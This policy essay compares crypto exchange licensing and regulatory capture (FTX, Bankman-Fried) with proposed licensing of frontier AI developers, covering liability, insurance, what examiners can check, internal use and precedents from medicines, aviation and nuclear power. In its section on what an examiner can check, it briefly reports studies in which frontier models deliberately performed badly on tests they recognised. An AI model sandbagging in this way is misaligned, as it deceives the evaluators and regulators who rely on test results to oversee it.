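Existing firms also try to influence the permanent rules. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, partly because it can keep competitors out. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator or legislature ends up serving the firms it is supposed to control.

FTX is the obvious example of a crypto firm that supported regulation of its own industry. In August 2022 Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Agriculture Committee, introduced the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. It would have required platforms that traded bitcoin and similar assets to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's chief executive, had testified before the committee that February,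 and he publicly supported the bill. He also gave about $40 million to political campaigns in that year's elections.

Supporters of decentralised finance feared that the bill would impose an exchange's duties on software that no company ran. In October Bankman-Fried published his own proposals, in which he accepted that some websites giving access to such software might need a licence. Erik Voorhees, whose company ShapeShift had left New York over the BitLicense, attacked the proposals in a public debate. FTX collapsed two weeks later, and the bill never reached a vote in the Senate.

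The evidence for attempted capture is fairly strong. FTX had told investors that its licences were a competitive advantage, and the federal bill it supported would have made it more respectable while making it harder for some rivals to compete. But the bill also required platforms to keep customers' property separate from their own and to manage conflicts of interest, which FTX was secretly failing to do. A company can support a good rule for selfish reasons, or expect that nobody will enforce it. If the bill had become law, customers of FTX's American exchange might have been safer. It would have done little for customers of FTX's much larger foreign exchange, which did not accept Americans and was where most of the money disappeared.

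### AI developers and the charge of capture

Sam Altman faced the same suspicion after he proposed a federal AI licence to senators in 2023, although he also said the rules should not burden small companies. Developers have since disagreed about specific bills. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of very large models take precautions against catastrophes. Anthropic criticised the first version but concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower California law that mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents.

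In October 2025 David Sacks, then AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and argued that it was behind a wave of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had supported an exemption in SB 53 for developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that start-ups were among its most important customers.

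The exemption works well for most start-ups. A firm with 30 employees that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model would never come near the threshold. If Anthropic mainly wanted to burden small companies, it would have had little reason to support excluding them from the heaviest duties. The large developers are also split, so they are unlikely to be jointly using safety law to keep out competitors.

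Unlike typical start-ups, the companies most able to challenge an established frontier developer need billions of dollars for chips, and they will cross the revenue threshold for regulation if they succeed. Suppose that threshold is $500 million a year and compliance costs $50 million a year. A company that has just crossed it would spend a tenth of its revenue on compliance, while one that earns $50 billion would spend a thousandth. Graduated duties, like the size tiers in the FRONTIER Act, make the increase in costs less sudden but do not remove the larger company's advantage.

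An established developer can also gain from rules that match what it already does. If it has a security team and a published safety framework, a law requiring both costs it almost nothing, while a rival has to build them from scratch. The requirement may still be justified, since the rival may have been saving money by being careless. To judge whether it is, legislators can ask whether a cheaper rule would reduce the danger as much. A duty to protect weights from theft would probably pass this test at any company that trains frontier models. A duty to have ten years of audited accounts would fail it, because it would exclude almost every newcomer without making anyone safer.

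## How far crypto markets resemble frontier AI

A lesson from crypto licensing applies to AI only if the cause of the problem in crypto is also present in AI. Crypto exchanges and frontier AI developers differ in whom they can harm, when the harm occurs, what an examiner can check, how many of them there are, and which laws already cover them.

### Who has compared them

Few writers have compared the regulation of crypto and AI in any detail. Those who mention both are mostly arguing about whether to regulate AI, and they draw opposite conclusions from crypto. In the Bloomberg column *AI and Crypto Are Becoming Regulatory Frenemies*, Brown (2023) likened early rules for both to Britain's "Red Flag" act of 1865, which required every self-propelled vehicle to have a crew of three, one of whom walked 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

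In *The Risk And Reward Of Federal Approach To AI Regulation*, Devlin-Brown, Lauber and Andujar (2025), three lawyers at Covington & Burling, cite crypto as a warning against regulating AI without new legislation. They say that regulation by enforcement under old statutes hampered the crypto industry, and fear that 50 state attorneys general will do the same to AI.

Others use FTX to accuse AI developers of bad faith. In February 2025 the political newsletter From the New World claimed that developers had copied an "SBF strategy", its name for Sam Bankman-Fried's attempt at regulatory capture. The newsletter also points out that Bankman-Fried was a major investor in Anthropic, which is true but is poor evidence that developers copied his lobbying plan.

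The parallel with FTX is also weaker than it was in 2023, because Sam Altman, the best-known developer to ask for a licence, has changed his mind. He told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval of models in advance would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* likewise reports that OpenAI resists approval before release, though it supports evaluation and disclosure. Bankman-Fried, by contrast, supported his preferred bill until FTX collapsed. Altman's change of mind doesn't show what his motives were in 2023, but a company that wanted licensing to keep out competitors would have had good reason to keep asking for it.

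Researchers studying AI licensing usually look to older industries. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, compare AI with medicines, and *Certified Safe* (2024) compares it with aircraft. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from finance, but uses the capital rules that banks have followed since the 2008 crisis. The argument that crypto licences hold lessons for AI licences therefore combines two literatures that have developed mostly separately.

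### Who bears the loss

When an exchange fails, most of the losers are its own customers, who chose to open an account and cannot lose more than they had in it. Money can also make up for much of the loss. *Exploring the AI and Crypto Intersection*, a podcast by the law firm Wiley, reports that FTX's repayment plan offered up to 118 per cent of their claims to the roughly 98 per cent of creditors who were owed $50,000 or less. The claims were valued at the low crypto prices of November 2022, so this figure overstates how well creditors did. Part of the money came from selling FTX's shares in Anthropic.

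Crypto can also harm outsiders, for example when an exchange helps a ransomware gang collect payments. But the harms that motivate proposals to license AI developers fall mainly on people who never used the model, such as the victims of an engineered disease or a cyberattack on a power grid. These people can't protect themselves by choosing a more careful developer, and those who die can't be compensated.

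The developer might also be unable to pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if its assets would not cover the damages a court could order. An article in Lawfare argues that frontier developers are in this position, since an AI system could help somebody do more damage than Hurricane Katrina, which cost an estimated $125 billion. Victims would go without full compensation, and developers would have too little reason to prevent the harm in the first place. The second effect follows from what a precaution is worth to the developer:

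value of a precaution to the developer = reduction in the chance of an accident × the smaller of (damage, what the developer can pay)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $3 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion accident by one percentage point. It prevents $10 billion of expected damage, so it is worth buying. But a developer that could pay at most $100 billion in damages would save only $1 billion in expected payments, so it would be rational for it not to buy the safeguard.

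Developers have become much richer, but they still might not be able to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites reports from autumn 2026 that Anthropic planned to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, about 16 times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. That valuation is not cash, and it would probably collapse after a catastrophe. Anthropic had also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it under contracts it could not cancel. In a bankruptcy, those suppliers would compete with the victims for the remaining assets.

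Exchanges can also be judgment-proof, as FTX was. But a rule can require an exchange to hold every coin it owes, which covers the full amount its customers could lose. No developer could set aside enough to cover the worst AI accident, so legal scholars have suggested other ways to make the threat of liability effective.

An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes that frontier companies share liability for any catastrophic damage that the responsible company can't cover, as US insurers do when one of them fails. If five developers could each pay $100 billion and one caused $400 billion of damage, the other four would owe $300 billion between them. Each developer would have a reason to watch its rivals' safety practices, although a careful company might have to pay for a careless one. The five still couldn't cover any damage above $500 billion.

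A commentary from LawAI proposes that when a model causes a small accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the risk the company took. This gives developers a reason to be careful while they can still pay. However, it requires a court to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, and it does nothing if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

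Compulsory insurance is another possibility. An insured company may become less careful because somebody else pays, but an insurer can offset this by inspecting the company, charging more for risky behaviour or refusing cover. Trout (2025) concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that compulsory insurance could reduce catastrophic risk from AI if the law required cover only for catastrophes and stopped developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. He favours one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.

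AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make catastrophe bonds a condition of a licence. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would pay out no more than investors had put in, so even they could not cover the largest disasters.

Slow drafting and generous treatment of existing firms could therefore both cost more in AI than they did in crypto.

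### What an examiner can check

An exchange's main promise is that it holds the coins it owes, and an examiner can check this. The exchange lists each customer's balance and the blockchain addresses where it keeps the coins. It signs a message with the private keys to prove that it controls those addresses, and the examiner compares the coins held there with the total owed to customers. A dishonest exchange might leave out some debts or borrow coins for the day of the inspection, but everyone agrees on what to measure.

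There is no agreed measure of how safe a model is, a gap that Carpenter and Ezell explain by comparison with medicines. Under approval regulation, as they define it, a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. This works for medicines because researchers know most of the ways a drug can injure people, such as liver damage, and can count the injuries in a trial. For example, if 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, a regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000.

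Nobody can run a trial like this for an AI catastrophe. Testers may be able to describe an event but have no basis for estimating its probability, and they may not think of the event that actually happens. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests banks underwent before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use, and Mehta cites studies in which frontier models deliberately did badly on tests they recognised.

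Medicines also have the advantage that every tablet of a given drug contains the same molecule, so a regulator can use data from thousands of patients to assess one product. But developers and their customers keep changing AI models by training them further or connecting them to new tools, so a test of the original may reveal little about the version that people use.

Mehta tries to give AI something closer to a bank's capital ratio. One of his three measures is the number of hours experts spend attacking a model, weighted by their independence and access. An hour by a fully independent tester counts in full if she can examine the model's internal workings, but as only 0.2 hours if she has an ordinary customer's access. Models with low totals would need stricter controls, such as isolation from outside networks. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders and accepts that a heavily tested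 model is not always safer. The total measures the effort spent on testing and leaves out what the testers found.

Carpenter and Ezell think this lack of well-defined risks and the difficulty of enforcing tests are perhaps the most important obstacles to licensing AI the way governments license medicines. They expect the risks to become better defined as methods improve. Until then, an AI licence will be a weaker signal than a well-enforced crypto licence. It will also be harder to draft, because lawmakers have no rule for AI as simple as requiring a firm to hold one coin for every coin it owes.

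### Few firms instead of thousands

Crypto regulators dealt with large numbers of small firms, whereas a frontier AI authority might have fewer than a dozen applicants, which should make its work easier. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with a few large companies, because the regulator can get to know them all. Large companies can also afford compliance departments, whose reports make the companies easier to observe. *Certified Safe* likewise cites the small number of models as an argument for licensing.

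A regulator also has more influence over companies that must keep applying for approval. Drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company has to stay on good terms with the regulator that will decide on its next drug. Frontier developers depend at least as heavily on their next model. An exchange needs fewer new approvals once it has its licence, so the regulator has less influence over it.

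An authority with a dozen applicants is unlikely to repeat Estonia's mass licensing, though it may find it hard to refuse any of them. A regulator can close an exchange with 200 customers without much difficulty, but closing a developer whose models run in hospitals and government offices would harm many people who rely on them. Developers could use this as leverage when negotiating with the authority.

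The authority would also start with far less information than financial regulators have. Carpenter and Ezell report that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and regulators follow hundreds of indicators for each bank every quarter. Many AI developers hesitate to share information about their models, and some do not write down the details of their internal tests.

More companies could build capable models if better algorithms make them cheaper to build. Carpenter and Ezell also note that the companies that deploy models often did not train them. A hospital software firm may change a model in ways that affect its safety without the staff or inside knowledge to test it. A law that covered all such firms would have as many applicants as the crypto regimes did.

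### Existing law

Crypto regulators could use finance's international bodies as well as its rules. Arner and colleagues describe how the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, published recommendations for crypto in July 2023, eight months after FTX failed. The leaders of the G20 countries endorsed them that September. Arner and colleagues list the EU, Britain, Japan, Singapore and several others as adopting broadly similar rules, while China keeps strong prohibitions.

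No comparable network of AI regulators exists, and in the United States no agency has general authority over frontier models. Devlin-Brown and colleagues review the agencies that have some relevant power. The Federal Trade Commission deals mostly with consumer fraud, so it has pursued companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do. The Securities and Exchange Commission protects investors, and has brought similar cases against companies that raised money for AI they did not have. The Department of Justice can prosecute crimes but cannot write rules for AI models. The Food and Drug Administration regulates AI in medical devices, and the Department of Commerce controls exports of advanced chips, but neither has general authority to decide whether a model is safe to release. The gap is smaller in the EU, where the AI Act imposes duties on developers.

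Devlin-Brown and colleagues conclude that Congress should write a new law. Their crypto example only partly supports this, because they claim that applying old rules held the industry back but do not measure the effect. Old law also did some good, since prosecutors used ordinary fraud statutes to convict Bankman-Fried. Relying on such laws is less useful for AI if the harm is too large to punish or compensate for afterwards.

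The lack of existing law therefore makes slow drafting more harmful in AI, because fewer rules apply in the meantime. It may also make drafting slower, because AI drafters have to invent many of their rules, while MiCA's drafters could adapt decades of rules on capital, custody and conflicts of interest.

### Harm before release

A crypto exchange can lose customers' coins only after it opens, so requiring a licence before opening allows regulators to act before nearly all the harm. A deployment licence for AI may come too late, because the model could be stolen before release. Medicines rarely pose this problem. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf and endangers nobody.

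Developers also use their models before they sell them. Mehta notes that the most capable versions often go to a company's own researchers first, and that this internal use is among the least regulated parts of the industry. The break-in at Hugging Face was an early example of the danger.

An authority would find internal use hard to police, because there are no customers to complain and no website to block. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal use first among the main challenges for a licensing regime. Training is easier to notice, since the data centre's owner can see very heavy use of computing power. A developer that owns its data centre might have to let officials monitor it.

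Lawmakers can copy less from crypto when AI developers use their models internally, because crypto's rules for foreign firms and its transition periods both dealt with services that were open to customers.

### Closer precedents

Medicines are the better precedent for deciding whether to release a particular product. Their history also suggests that a testing regime can take decades to develop. The US government gained the power to remove unsafe drugs from the market in 1906, but companies did not have to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people. They did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. The regime's record is weaker after approval. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later, according to figures that Carpenter and Ezell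 cite.

*Certified Safe* proposes a model for cooperation between regulator and developer, adapted from the US process for approving a new aircraft type. The regulator would authorise training, then agree with the developer on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue conditions for its use. In support, *Certified Safe* cites American aviation's very low death rate. But the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing's own staff to check the design of the 737 MAX, which it approved and which then crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. An AI regulator with few experts could easily rely too much on developers in the same way.

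Nuclear power most closely resembles frontier AI in who is harmed and when. It has few operators, and an accident can injure people who never bought their electricity. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how a company needs separate permissions to build and operate a reactor, which resemble development and deployment licences for AI. American reactor operators must also contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than one operator's insurance covers, much like the shared liability proposed for AI. Common Dreams claims that licensing made the drug, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them. Whether the nuclear industry avoided serious damage is debatable, because American companies have completed very few reactors since the 1990s, though high costs and cheap gas also contributed.

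Crypto remains the closest precedent for introducing licensing in an industry that already serves millions of people over the internet. Its record is most useful on transition periods, cross-border sales and how firms advertise their licences, and least useful on how to examine an AI model.

### The four lessons applied to AI

The table also includes mobility, because few countries can host the data centres that frontier training needs, while an exchange can move easily.

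| Feature | Slow drafting | Relocation | False comfort from a licence | Existing firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Stronger: money may not repair the harm | Stronger: harm can cross borders | Changed: victims may never have relied on the licence | Stronger: one bad release may be irreversible |
| What an examiner can check | Stronger: drafters have no simple test to adopt | Stronger: lenient authorities are harder to identify | Stronger: an approval is weaker evidence | Stronger: a quick provisional check reveals little |
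| Number and size of firms | Weaker: officials can consult every developer | Changed: losing one developer matters more | Weaker: mass licensing is unlikely | Changed: the queue is short, but newcomers need billions |
| Existing law | Stronger: fewer rules apply meanwhile | Stronger: regulators have no established network | Little effect | Stronger: exempt firms have few other duties |
| When harm occurs | Stronger: damage can precede release | Changed: rules on sales miss internal use | Changed: approval at release comes after some of the risk | Changed: unreleased models matter too |
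| Mobility | Little effect | Weaker: training is hard to move | Little effect | Weaker: threats to leave are less credible |
| Overall | Stronger, because harm may be irreversible and little other law applies | Weaker, because training is hard to move, though sales from abroad remain easy | Changed in form, because buyers and governments may rely on the approval while outsiders bear the harm | Changed in form, because exempting a company would also exempt models it has not yet built |
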